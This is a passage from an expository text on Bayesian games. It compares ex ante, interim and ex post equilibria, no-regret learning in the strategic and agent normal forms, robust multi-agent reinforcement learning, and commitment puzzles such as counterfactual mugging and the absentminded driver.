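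$$\sum_{t_i}w_i(t_i)\sum_{t_{-i}}\eta_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(\pi(t),t)=\sum_t w(t)\,\frac{\eta_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)}{w_{-i}(t_{-i})}\,u_i(\pi(t),t).$$

The right side is the ex ante payoff in a game with common prior $w$ and rescaled payoffs. If a player thinks a rival's type has probability 0.8 and the artificial prior gives it 0.5, we multiply the player's payoffs against that type by 1.6. The ex ante equilibria of the rescaled game are the interim equilibria of the original, whichever weights we choose.

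This method can break down with a continuum of types. It needs an artificial prior under which no type believes in an event that the prior gives probability zero. Suppose everyone knows that all players have the same type. A player of type 0.3 is then certain that the others are also type 0.3, but an independent prior over a continuum can't give positive probability to every such point.

### How approximation separates them

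A type's probability doesn't matter for an exact equilibrium, as long as it is positive, but it matters a lot when we allow small gains from deviating. In an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can raise its ex ante payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. In an interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$, except for a set of types with total probability zero.

Every interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, because if no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the average gain over types is also at most $\varepsilon$. The converse is false. Suppose one type of one player has probability 0.001 and could gain 5 by changing its action, while every other type of every player already acts optimally. That player can raise its ex ante payoff by at most $0.001\times5=0.005$, so the policies are an ex ante 0.005-equilibrium, but they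 are not an interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below 5.

With finitely many types, the earlier bound on regret at a single input also applies here. If the rarest type has probability $q$, an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is an interim $\varepsilon/q$-equilibrium. With a continuum of types there is no such $q$, and the only remaining bound is on the probability of types at which a player could gain a lot. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ǫ-equilibria*, observe that a player in an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium may be able to gain any amount $B$ on a set of types with probability up to $\varepsilon/B$.

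The weights of an artificial prior also start to matter here. If we gave the rare type a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.001, its possible gain of 5 would add 2.5 to the weighted average, and the same policies would no longer look close to equilibrium. Any report of an approximate ex ante equilibrium should therefore include the probabilities used in the average.

### Games without approximate equilibria

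A game with a continuum of types can have approximate ex ante equilibria but no approximate interim equilibrium. The results here are about measurable policies, which are regular enough for averages over types to exist. In 2003, Robert Simon gave the first example of a game with no exact equilibrium in measurable policies, using three players. Hellman's *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) gives a simpler game that also has no approximate interim equilibrium when the tolerance is small enough. Hellman and Levy emphasise that this game still has ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibria for every positive $\varepsilon$.

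A coloring puzzle shows how this can happen. The task is to color each point on a circle red or blue so that a rotation by a fixed irrational fraction of a full turn always carries it to a point of the other color. Starting from any one point, repeated rotation gives an endless chain of distinct points, so we can alternate the colors along it. But no measurable coloring works for the whole circle. The rotation would swap the red and blue sets, so each would fill half the circle, and rotating twice would carry the red set back onto itself. But rotating twice is also an irrational rotation, and any measurable set that such a rotation carries onto itself must fill either none of the circle or all of it, except for a set of probability zero.

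If we allow a few mistakes, the puzzle becomes easy. Mark an arc that covers 0.1% of the circle, and start again with red whenever a chain enters it. Only the points that the rotation carries into the arc can have the wrong color, and they make up 0.1% of the circle. If each point is a type and a wrong color costs it 5, the average cost is at most 0.005, although each type that has the wrong color could gain 5. (An actual game also needs payoffs that discourage randomising, since otherwise every type could toss a coin.)

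Simon and Tomkowicz compare such a small set of badly behaved types to a firewall, because it absorbs the problems that the measurability requirement causes. Hellman and Levy prove that this remedy works in a broad class of games. In these games, each type considers at most countably many states possible, and the states link up in chains like those on the circle, a structure they call hyperfinite. Such games always have approximate ex ante equilibria, even when they have no approximate interim equilibria.

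Simon and Tomkowicz constructed a three-player game that has no ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in measurable policies for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/1000. It has no interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in measurable policies either, because every interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is also an ex ante one.

| Game | Approximate interim equilibrium | Approximate ex ante equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, two players | None for small enough $\varepsilon$ | Exists for every $\varepsilon>0$ |
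| Simon and Tomkowicz, three players | None for $\varepsilon\le1/1000$ | None for $\varepsilon\le1/1000$ |

Both rows refer to measurable policies. Each game has exact interim equilibria in non-measurable policies, but ordinary ex ante payoffs may not exist for those policies.

In the three-player game, each state contains an infinite tree of fair coin flips, where each flip leads to two branches. The payoffs push one player towards a parity rule, under which its action, coded as 0 or 1, is the remainder when the sum of the first coin flip and the player's actions at the two branches is divided by 2. The other two players pass on the information about those actions. Each action therefore depends on two others, rather than on one as for points on the circle.

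Simon and Tomkowicz show that an ex ante 1/1000-equilibrium would have to obey the parity rule on all but 0.4% of the space. They divide the space into ever smaller regions by fixing more coin flips. Under the parity rule, the less common of the two actions still takes up at least a third of a region on average, however small the regions become. But a measurable policy is nearly constant on almost all regions once they are small enough, so no such equilibrium exists.

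The tolerance of 1/1000 is tiny compared with the payoffs, which go up to 2,000, so the result doesn't rule out approximate equilibria with a larger tolerance. All these failures also occur only with infinitely many types. Jacobovic and colleagues prove that even then, an exact interim equilibrium exists whenever the players have finitely many actions and bounded payoffs and can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. Their example is a firm's managers, large investors and small investors.

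The stages can differ in more than their equilibria. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, construct an example in which players can't agree on any trade ex ante but do agree to trade once they know their types. The ex ante stage is hard to dismiss as a mere device if players would behave differently in it.

### Ex post equilibrium and two auctions

In an ex post equilibrium, no player could gain by changing their action after learning everyone's type. In the lunch game, Ben's policy of following his taste fails this test. If he goes to the café and Ann turns out to prefer the diner, he gets 0 but would have got 1 at the diner. No other policy would pass, because it would have to depend on Ann's type, which Ben can't see. The game therefore has no ex post equilibrium, even though it is finite and has an interim one.

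Auctions show the difference with a continuum of types. Two bidders want the same item, and their values for it are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose the rival bids half of their value. A bid of $b\le1/2$ then wins if the rival's value is below $2b$, which has probability $2b$, so a bidder with value $v$ expects

$$2b\,(v-b).$$

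The derivative is $2v-4b$, so the best bid is $b=v/2$. Bids above 1/2 cost more without winning more often. It is therefore an interim equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value, and a bidder with value $v$ then expects a payoff of $v^2/2$.

Afterwards, however, a bidder often wishes they had bid differently. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. If the rival's value is 0.3, the rival bids 0.15, and the bidder wins but pays almost 0.25 more than necessary. If the rival's value is 0.9, the rival bids 0.45, and the bidder loses an item that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit of nearly 0.35. The bidder expects to earn 0.32, but would expect about 0.55 if they could see the rival's bid first and barely beat it.

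The winner could almost always have won with a lower bid, and the loser could have won at a profit unless the winner's value was at least twice their own. A bidder with value $v$ therefore has some regret with probability $2v$ if $v$ is below 1/2 and with probability 1 otherwise. Averaged over all values, the probability of regret is 3/4.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other bid. Suppose both bidders bid their true values, and consider one with value $v$ whose rival bids $y$. If $y<v$, the truthful bid wins and earns $v-y$. Any other winning bid earns the same, and a losing bid earns nothing. If $y>v$, the truthful bid loses, and winning would have cost more than the item is worth. Neither bidder therefore regrets bidding truthfully, whatever the two values are, so truthful bidding is an ex post equilibrium.

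The expected payoffs of the two auctions don't reveal this difference. In the second-price auction, a bidder with value $v$ expects

$$\int_0^v(v-y)\,dy=\frac{v^2}{2},$$

exactly as in the first-price auction. The ex ante payoff is 1/6 in both. The regret only becomes visible when we look at each combination of values separately.

### What each equilibrium requires of beliefs

In all three kinds of equilibrium, each player takes the others' policies as given, but the probabilities it needs differ. For an ex ante equilibrium, each player needs a distribution over everyone's types, including its own. With finitely many types, the probabilities of its own types don't affect which policy is best as long as they are all positive. For an interim equilibrium, a player knows its own type and needs probabilities only for the others' types.

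In the first-price auction, an interim equilibrium can be very sensitive to those probabilities. Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 learns that the rival's value is uniform on $[0,0.5]$, while the rival still bids half of that value. The rival then never bids more than 0.25, so a bid of 0.25 is enough to win and earns 0.55, while the old bid of 0.4 earns only 0.4. In the second-price auction, learning this would not change the bidder's best bid.

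An ex post equilibrium does not depend on probabilities. If a policy is best for every combination of types, it is best on average under any belief about them. Conversely, policies that form an interim equilibrium under all possible beliefs also form an ex post equilibrium, because those beliefs include certainty about any one combination.

Ex post equilibrium still relies on the other players following their policies. Suppose Ann always prefers the diner. Both going there is an ex post equilibrium whichever type Ben is, but if Ann went to the café by mistake, Ben would do better to go there too. Truthful bidding in the second-price auction doesn't rely on the rival following a particular policy, because it is best against every bid the rival could make. Game theorists call such a policy dominant.

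## Learning agents: regret over a whole strategy and regret for each type

Agents that learn a game by playing it many times adjust to their past payoffs, and what they learn depends on what they compare those payoffs with. An agent can compare them with what another policy would have earned on average, or make the same comparison separately for each of its types. With finitely many types, all of positive probability, both comparisons lead to the same exact Nash equilibria, in which the players choose independently. The results can differ when the players' actions become correlated, as they often do when everyone learns from the same history.

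### One game in two forms

Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, describes two standard ways to turn a Bayesian game into one without private information. In the strategic form, each player chooses a complete policy (game theorists call it a strategy) before learning its type, and receives the ex ante payoff. In the agent normal form, every type of every player is a separate player that chooses a single action. Chance then draws one type for each original player, and the types not drawn receive 0.

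A player with 10 actions and 20 types has $10^{20}$ deterministic policies to choose from in the strategic form. The agent normal form replaces this player with 20 players who have 10 actions each.

In the agent normal form, a type earns nothing when chance draws another type, so its payoff is $P(t_i)\,U_i(\pi\mid t_i)$, the interim payoff times the type's probability. Multiplying by the probability doesn't change which action is best, so the two forms have the same Nash equilibria. But it makes a mistake at a rare type look smaller, as the ex ante average does.

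### Regret against a fixed alternative

So far, regret has meant the payoff lost compared with the best action on each input. Research on repeated games mostly uses external regret, which compares a player's results with those of the best single alternative, used in every round against the same play by the others. Let $g^\tau(t_i,a)$ be the expected payoff of type $t_i$ from action $a$ in round $\tau$, given the other players' policies in that round. If the player uses policy $\pi_i^\tau$ in round $\tau$, the external regret of type $t_i$ per round is

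$$R(t_i)=\max_a\frac1T\sum_{\tau=1}^T\big[g^\tau(t_i,a)-g^\tau(t_i,\pi_i^\tau(t_i))\big].$$

In the strategic form, the alternative is a complete policy $s$, and the regret is

$$R=\max_s\frac1T\sum_{\tau=1}^T\sum_{t_i}P(t_i)\big[g^\tau(t_i,s(t_i))-g^\tau(t_i,\pi_i^\tau(t_i))\big]=\sum_{t_i}P(t_i)\,R(t_i).$$

The last step works because $s$ can take a different action for each type. The result has the same form as the earlier formula for average regret, but external regret can be negative, since a player who varies its actions may do better than any fixed action. Negative regret at one type can therefore cancel positive regret at another.

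A variant of the lunch game shows the cancellation. Ann now has only one type, and Ben is free or busy with equal probability. Ann goes to the café or the diner, and Ben can go to either place or stay at his desk. Ann earns 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Ben also earns 1 if they meet, and 0 if he stays at his desk. If he goes out and misses her, he earns 0 when free and −2 when busy.

Suppose Ann alternates between the café and the diner on a schedule that Ben knows. When free, he goes where she is, and when busy, he always goes to the café. Free Ben earns 1 per round, while always going to the same place would earn 0.5, so his external regret is −0.5. Busy Ben averages $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-2)=-0.5$, while staying at his desk would earn 0, so his external regret is 0.5. Weighting the two types equally, the regret of the whole policy is $0.5\times(-0.5)+0.5\times0.5=0$. A learner that monitors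 only this total would miss busy Ben's regret.

If every player's external regret goes to zero or below, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over everyone's actions, possibly correlated, in which no player can gain by committing to a fixed alternative before seeing the action it assigns them. The lunch schedule is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the strategic form, because Ann has no regret either, but not of the agent normal form, where busy Ben would switch to his desk.

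*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies learners that have no regret for each type. In its model, each role has a population of players, with one member for each type. In each round, one member is drawn at random from each population to play, independently of the other draws. If all members use no-regret algorithms, play converges with probability one to the coarse correlated equilibria of the agent normal form. A member needs to observe only its own payoffs and doesn't have to know how likely the other types are.

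The result also limits how much welfare a group can lose when its members learn selfishly. Hartline and colleagues show that long-run total welfare is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum in simultaneous first-price auctions where extra items are worth less to a bidder who already has some.

Some algorithms that choose whole policies still control regret at each type. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoff. With learning rate $\eta$, the weight of policy $s$ is proportional to

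$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_\tau\sum_{t_i}P(t_i)\,g^\tau(t_i,s(t_i))\Big)=\prod_{t_i}\exp\Big(\eta P(t_i)\sum_\tau g^\tau(t_i,s(t_i))\Big).$$

The product has one factor for each type, so Hedge over whole policies is the same as running a separate Hedge for each type with learning rate $\eta P(t_i)$. Hedge then learns 500 times more slowly for a type with probability 0.001 than for one with probability 0.5.

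### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Fujii objects that coarse correlated equilibria are usually unnatural, because they assume that players follow a recommendation even when they would gain by ignoring it. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation after seeing it. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees a red light has good reason to stop.

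The matching measure for learners is swap regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing every action $a$ it took with another action $\varphi(a)$, for the best choice of the function $\varphi$. For example, a player might find that it should have gone to the diner every time it went to the café. In the agent normal form, each type has its own $\varphi$, which replaces one action with another. In the strategic form, $\varphi$ replaces one complete policy with another, so the new action at one type may depend on what the old policy prescribed for a different type.

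| Regret that goes to zero | What the player could change | Limit of play |
|---|---|---|
| External, strategic form | All types together, to one fixed policy | Coarse correlated equilibria of the strategic form |
| External, agent normal form | One type, to one fixed action | Coarse correlated equilibria of the agent normal form |
| Swap, strategic form | Each complete policy, to another | Correlated equilibria of the strategic form |
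| Swap, agent normal form | Each action of one type, to another | Correlated equilibria of the agent normal form |

A mediator can run the lunch game by flipping a fair coin to pick the café or the diner, sending Ann and free Ben there, and telling busy Ben to stay at his desk. In the agent normal form, busy Ben hears only "stay at your desk", so he learns nothing about the coin. Going to either place would earn him −0.5 on average, so he stays. Free Ben and Ann also do best to obey, so the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium.

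In the strategic form, Ben receives the complete policy, such as "go to the café if free and stay at your desk if busy". He can infer that Ann is at the café and go there even when busy, which raises his ex ante payoff from 0.5 to 1. The arrangement is therefore not a correlated equilibrium of the strategic form. This problem can't arise in a Nash equilibrium, because Ann chooses independently and Ben can't learn anything about her from his instructions for one type.

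The strategic form is thus stricter for swap regret, although it is more lenient for external regret. Learning directly in the strategic form is also harder. Fujii cites an algorithm by Blum and Mansour whose swap regret over $T$ rounds with $m$ actions grows no faster than $\sqrt{Tm\log m}$. If each of $10^{20}$ policies counts as an action, this bound is useless for any realistic number of rounds.

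A mediator could try to keep busy Ben from learning about the coin by asking for his type first and sending only the instruction for that type. But busy Ben would then claim to be free, so this arrangement is not a communication equilibrium, which requires that no player can gain by misreporting its type, disobeying the recommendation, or doing both.

In the original lunch game, where Ann had two types, asking Ann her type does help. She doesn't care where Ben goes, so she has no reason to lie, and the mediator can always send Ben to meet her, which raises his average payoff from 1 to 1.5. No distribution over policies chosen in advance can achieve this, because Ben's action has to depend on Ann's type. Fujii groups such equilibrium concepts as Bayes correlated equilibria, and gives an efficient algorithm for a form of swap regret that leads learners to communication equilibria.

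Even zero external regret for every type does not ensure that bidders learn the usual equilibrium of an auction. In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) study bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique and matches the Nash equilibrium if bidders use the same smooth strategies and their bids never decrease with value. For first-price auctions, the proof also requires either that higher values be less common than lower ones throughout the range or that bids strictly increase with value. Without such a condition, bidders can settle on pooling their bids at a low price. The uniform values in the earlier auction example lie on the boundary of the condition on values, where numerical experiments suggest that bidders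 still approach equilibrium.

### Agents with a possibly faulty teammate

The choice between an average over types and a judgement about the current type also comes up in training cooperative agents. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams in which one agent may malfunction or be controlled by an attacker. Whether there is a faulty agent, and which one it is, is drawn at random before each episode. In training, half of the episodes had no faulty agent, and in the rest each agent was equally likely to be faulty.

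Here $\theta$ lists which agents are faulty, $H$ is the history of what an agent has observed and done, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected future reward from state $s$. The paper's "ex ante" policy $\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the faulty agent's policy. Its "ex interim" policy solves the same problem with $p(\theta\mid H)$ in place of $p(\theta)$. Both average over who is faulty and assume the worst about what a faulty agent does. With four agents, the prior probability that a particular teammate is faulty is 12.5%. If that teammate then does something 20 times as likely from a faulty agent as from a sound one, the posterior probability is about 74%. The ex ante rule still uses 12.5%.

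This makes the paper's ex ante rule weaker than an ordinary ex ante plan. For a fixed attacker, the plan with the best average over complete episodes already depends on the evidence, just as the walker's plan depended on the weather forecast.

Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case attacker as time goes to infinity. The proof assumes a finite number of types, each with positive prior probability. It relies on beliefs converging to the true type, after which the ex interim policy is optimal for that type. But an actual episode may be too short for beliefs to converge, and the proof doesn't establish which policy is better before the limit. Beliefs also can't converge if a faulty agent keeps behaving exactly like a sound one.

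For the experiments, Li and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate from the history which agents were faulty, and fed its estimate to the policy as an extra input. They tested the method in a two-player matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging, where agents cooperate to collect food on a grid, and in a StarCraft II battle of four units against three. The tests used attackers trained against the finished policies, randomly acting teammates, noisy observations and attackers trained on other methods.

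| Environment | Highest reward attainable under attack | Average gain over baselines across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft II | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the strongest attackers, the method came close to the highest attainable reward in all three environments. It matched a version that received the true type, and it cooperated about as well as a standard method when no agent was faulty.

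The relevant baseline for the choice of criterion is EAR-MAPPO, the same method without the belief. In StarCraft II, its agents sometimes retreated skilfully, but they split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, two of them mistook the faulty agent's advance for help and withdrew, leaving a weak teammate exposed. The agents with beliefs concentrated their fire and protected weakened teammates.

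However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interim criterion. Training with beliefs still maximizes an average over episodes, but it changes the information available to the policy and to the network that estimates its value. According to the listed settings, the policy network is also feed-forward and has no memory, while the belief network is recurrent and summarizes past observations, so some of the gain may come from memory alone. A fairer test would give the baseline a recurrent policy and train both on the same episodes. The experiment is good evidence for giving agents a learned belief about their teammates, but much weaker evidence for changing the criterion.

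### Learning payoffs before or after the type

Researchers can also include or leave out the type when they train a model of a game's payoffs. Gatchel and Wellman (2026), in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, did both for a simulated auction of search advertisements. Five advertisers competed for four slots using ten possible bidding strategies. An advertiser's type was its value for a click and its quality score. The publisher set a reserve, which was the minimum for quality score times bid.

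Each model learned from one million simulator queries with reserves up to 8. Gatchel and Wellman divided these queries in six ways, ranging from 10,000 combinations of reserve and opponents' strategies with 100 observations each to 200,000 combinations with 5 each. The ex ante networks trained on the average payoff for each combination. The interim networks trained on the individual observations, with the advertiser's type as an additional input. To compare the two, the researchers averaged the interim predictions over thousands of randomly drawn types.

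With at least 5,000 drawn types, the payoff errors were similar on the trained range. Above a reserve of 8, the ex ante error rose sharply, while the interim error stayed low. The researchers then used the models to search for equilibria at 300 reserves and checked each candidate with new simulations. They rejected a candidate if a player could gain more than 0.01 by switching to another of the ten strategies. The averages over the six networks of each kind were:

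| Result | Ex ante model | Interim model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches ending in a rejected candidate, reserves up to 8 | 1.58% | 1.52% |
| Searches ending in a rejected candidate, reserves above 8 | 43.71% | 1.85% |
| Searches that failed because all predicted payoffs were zero, reserves above 8 | 8.69% | 0% |
| Reserves above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium, out of 140 | 69.17 | 2.17 |

This is probably because few advertisers can meet a high reserve, but those who do can earn a lot. The simulation's distributions imply that at most about 32% of types can meet a reserve of 8, and about 9% can meet a reserve of 15. An interim model can learn how payoffs depend on whether a type meets the reserve, and apply this at higher reserves. An ex ante model receives only the average of the many zeros and few large payoffs.

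The advantage depended on the training data. When Gatchel and Wellman removed all examples with reserves above 4 or 5, the two kinds of model extrapolated about equally well, and both did badly with even narrower ranges. The smaller datasets may explain part of this, since they kept the network settings they had tuned on the full data.

Both models are used to find an ex ante equilibrium among only ten strategies, so an advertiser that knows its type may still prefer a different one of the ten. Gatchel and Wellman divided the types into five equally likely groups, used the interim model to pick the best of the ten strategies for each group, and combined these choices into a new strategy. If the other advertisers kept to the equilibrium, switching to the combined strategy raised an advertiser's average payoff by roughly 3% or more at the reserves with the highest revenue. These gains exceeded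 the tolerance of 0.01, so the confirmed equilibria are no longer equilibria within that tolerance once combined strategies are allowed. The publisher would have to solve the larger game before choosing a reserve.

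## Commitment and forgetting: when the best plan and the best act differ

A best plan consists of best acts only if the payoff of an act on one input, and the probability of each input, don't depend on the rest of the policy. This condition can fail if other people react to the policy as a whole, or if the agent meets the same input several times and can't tell the occasions apart. The best plan can then prescribe an act that looks wrong once the input arrives, even for an agent that maximises expected payoff under a single prior.

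### Paying a predictor

*Counterfactual Mugging*, by Vladimir Nesov, poses a well-known problem about reactions to a policy. Omega, an honest and perfectly accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

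If the agent pays with probability $q$ and Omega gives the reward with the same probability, the plan is worth

$$\tfrac12\times10{,}000\,q-\tfrac12\times100\,q=4{,}950\,q$$

in advance. The best plan is therefore always to pay. But on tails, paying loses 100 and refusing loses nothing.

Average regret no longer equals the weighted sum of the regrets on each input. An agent that refuses to pay takes the best action on tails and has no choice to make on heads. It therefore has no regret on either input, but its average payoff is 4,950 below the best available. The agent that pays has the best average payoff but a regret of 100 on tails.

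The main argument for paying is that anyone who could choose a policy before the toss would choose this one, and the plan already allowed for tails. Nor can an agent collect the reward by planning to pay and then changing its mind, because Omega rewards only agents that really would pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, updateless decision theory recommends paying because the decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch. (An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before any evidence arrived.)

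Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes, and they refuse to pay because paying can't change how the coin landed. Evidential decision theorists count whatever an act is evidence for. They also refuse, because the agent already knows that the coin came up tails, so paying is no evidence that it will get the reward.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* questions the source of the two probabilities of one half in the calculation. They are right for someone choosing a policy before the toss, but by the time Omega asks, the agent's own probability for heads is zero. More accurate probabilities wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the agent should choose from its position before the toss or after learning the result. Before the toss, even a 1% chance of heads would justify the plan.

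According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. Over 1,000 encounters, an agent that always pays would gain about 4.95 million dollars. But if paying today affects what Omega predicts next time, a causal decision theorist also has a reason to pay, so the repeated case does little to show whether an agent should pay when Omega asks only once.

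The calculation made in advance is the relevant one for someone who designs an agent and then releases it, provided the designer correctly anticipates which predictors the agent might meet. Paying is the better plan if Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. A greater risk than inaccurate predictions is another kind of predictor, one that gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If such predictors make up more than about a third of those the agent might meet, refusing becomes the better plan.

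### A designer who already knows the state

The same conflict can arise without a predictor when a policy determines what other people believe. In *Information Design by an Informed Designer*, Koessler and Skreta (2021) consider a government that wants a foreign investor to invest in the country. The state of the economy is good with probability 1/6 and bad otherwise. The government chooses a disclosure rule, which specifies the message the investor will receive in each state. The state is the input and the message is the action.

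The investor stays out if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, invests if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and both invests and manages the project if it is 2/3 or higher. Whatever the state, the government gets 0 if the investor stays out, 2 if the investor only invests, and 3 if the investor also manages the project.

Before it knows the state, the government does best with a rule that recommends investing whenever the state is good and 40% of the time when it is bad. After this recommendation, the probability of the good state is

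$$\frac{1/6}{1/6+(5/6)\times0.4}=\frac13,$$

which is just enough to make the investor follow it. The recommendation works in the bad state only because the government also sends it in the good state.

If the government already knows that the state is good, it prefers to prove this, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. But if it would always do so when the state is good, an investor who saw the old rule would infer that the state was bad and stay out. The investor can therefore infer what the government knows from the rule it chooses.

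| Disclosure rule | Payoff in the good state | Payoff in the bad state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveal the state | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best rule ex ante | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Best rule among the interim optimal ones | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Koessler and Skreta call a rule interim optimal if the other players will follow its recommendations and there is no credible alternative to it. An alternative is credible if, under some belief about the state, the players would follow it and the designer would do strictly better with it in every state that is possible under that belief. The best interim optimal rule here always recommends "invest and manage" in the good state and recommends it 10% of the time in the bad one. The government loses a quarter of the best average because it can't commit before it learns the state.

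An interim optimal rule always exists in this setting, which has finitely many states and actions, and it is always an equilibrium of the game in which the designer picks a rule after learning the state. If players would follow the best ex ante rule even if they knew the state, that rule is also interim optimal.

Whether the best plan and the best act agree can depend on the actions available. A later version, *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022), studies a prosecutor who knows whether a defendant is guilty and chooses how to investigate. If the judge can only acquit or impose 20 years in prison, the best plan ex ante is also interim optimal, because a prosecutor facing a guilty defendant already gets the highest possible payoff. If the judge can also impose 30 years on stronger evidence, a prosecutor facing a guilty defendant prefers full disclosure, just as the government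 does in the good state.

The prosecutor's original plan is technically still an equilibrium in the second case if the judge responds to any unexpected investigation by becoming certain that the defendant is innocent, and stays certain regardless of the evidence. Koessler and Skreta exclude such beliefs with the credibility condition.

In another of their examples, no belief the agent might hold can keep both types of designer to the plan. One type gets 3 if the agent takes action $a_1$ and 0 otherwise, and the other type gets 1 if the agent takes $a_2$ and 0 otherwise. The best plan ex ante gives them expected payoffs of 1 and 0, respectively. If the designer instead discloses nothing, the first type gains when the agent takes $a_1$ with a probability above 1/3, and the second type gains when that probability is below 1. At least one type therefore always wants to abandon the plan.

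### The absentminded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a conflict that involves only one person. A driver gets home by leaving the motorway at the second of two junctions, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first is worth 0, and never leaving is worth 1. At each junction, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Both junctions are therefore the same input, and a policy is a single probability $c$ of continuing.

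The driver reaches the second junction with probability $c$, so the average payoff is

$$\bar U(c)=4c(1-c)+c^2=4c-3c^2.$$

The derivative of the expected payoff is $4-6c$, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which yields 4/3. Always leaving yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. A single agent that forgets nothing never needs to randomise, but this driver does, because a deterministic policy can't take different actions at the two junctions.

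Now suppose the driver follows this plan and arrives at a junction. In 300 trips, there are 300 arrivals at the first junction and about 200 at the second, which suggests beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving now is worth

$$\tfrac35\times0+\tfrac25\times4=\tfrac85.$$

A driver who continues from the first junction and then returns to the plan expects $\tfrac13\times4+\tfrac23\times1=2$, while continuing from the second yields 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

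$$\tfrac35\times2+\tfrac25\times1=\tfrac85.$$

Since both actions are worth the same, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. (The figure exceeds 4/3 because it counts trips once per junction, and the trips that reach the second junction are the better ones.)

With other beliefs, the driver is no longer indifferent between leaving and continuing. Let $b$ be the driver's probability of being at the first junction. Leaving is worth $4(1-b)$ and continuing is worth $2b+(1-b)=1+b$, which are equal only at $b=3/5$. A driver who thinks the two junctions are equally likely prefers to leave.

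Piccione and Rubinstein's conflict is easiest to see with deterministic plans. The best of these is always to continue, which yields 1. A driver who follows it passes both junctions on every trip, so on arriving at a junction, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to yield $\tfrac12\times4=2$ on average, so the driver now wants to leave, despite having known in advance that this situation would arise. A driver who reasons this way at every junction leaves at the first one and gets 0.

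Allowing the driver to randomise doesn't always remove the conflict. Suppose the driver assumes that a new probability $c'$ will apply from now on, at the second junction as well if this is the first. The new plan then appears to be worth

$$b\,(4c'-3c'^2)+(1-b)(4-3c'),$$

which is highest at $c'=(7b-3)/(6b)$ when $b$ is at least 3/7. This equals the original 2/3 only if the driver is certain of being at the first junction.

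| Belief in the first junction | Value of leaving once | Value of continuing once | Best new $c'$ from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 5/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

With beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5, changing $c$ from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but a driver who always used 1/3 would average only 1. The calculation counts some of the effect of the change twice, because it counts a trip once for each junction the driver reaches while also assuming that one decision settles what happens at both.

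Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two ways to avoid this. The first weights each occasion by how often it arises, a belief rule called generalized thirding, and assumes that a deviation happens only once. This belief rule produces the 3/5 and 2/5 above. The second counts each complete route once, however many junctions it contains, a belief rule called generalized double halving, and assumes that a deviation applies at every junction. Every route passes a junction, so under this rule seeing one doesn't change the probabilities of the routes, and the value of a new plan is again $4c-3c^2$.

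Both rules matter in the Omega case if Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent exactly. An agent who hears the request then can't tell whether it is the real agent on tails or the simulated one on heads. If it gives each a probability of 1/2 and cares only about real money, paying has an expected value of 4,950 even after the request, so the best act matches the best plan.

But suppose Omega asks for 101 dollars on tails, offers only 100 on heads, and runs two identical simulations. Paying then loses 0.50 dollars on average. An agent that counts occasions gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it also assumes that all its copies act alike, it calculates that paying is worth $\tfrac23\times100-\tfrac13\times101=33$ dollars. Counting each outcome of the coin once gives the correct value of −0.50.

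### Two equilibria between an agent's decisions

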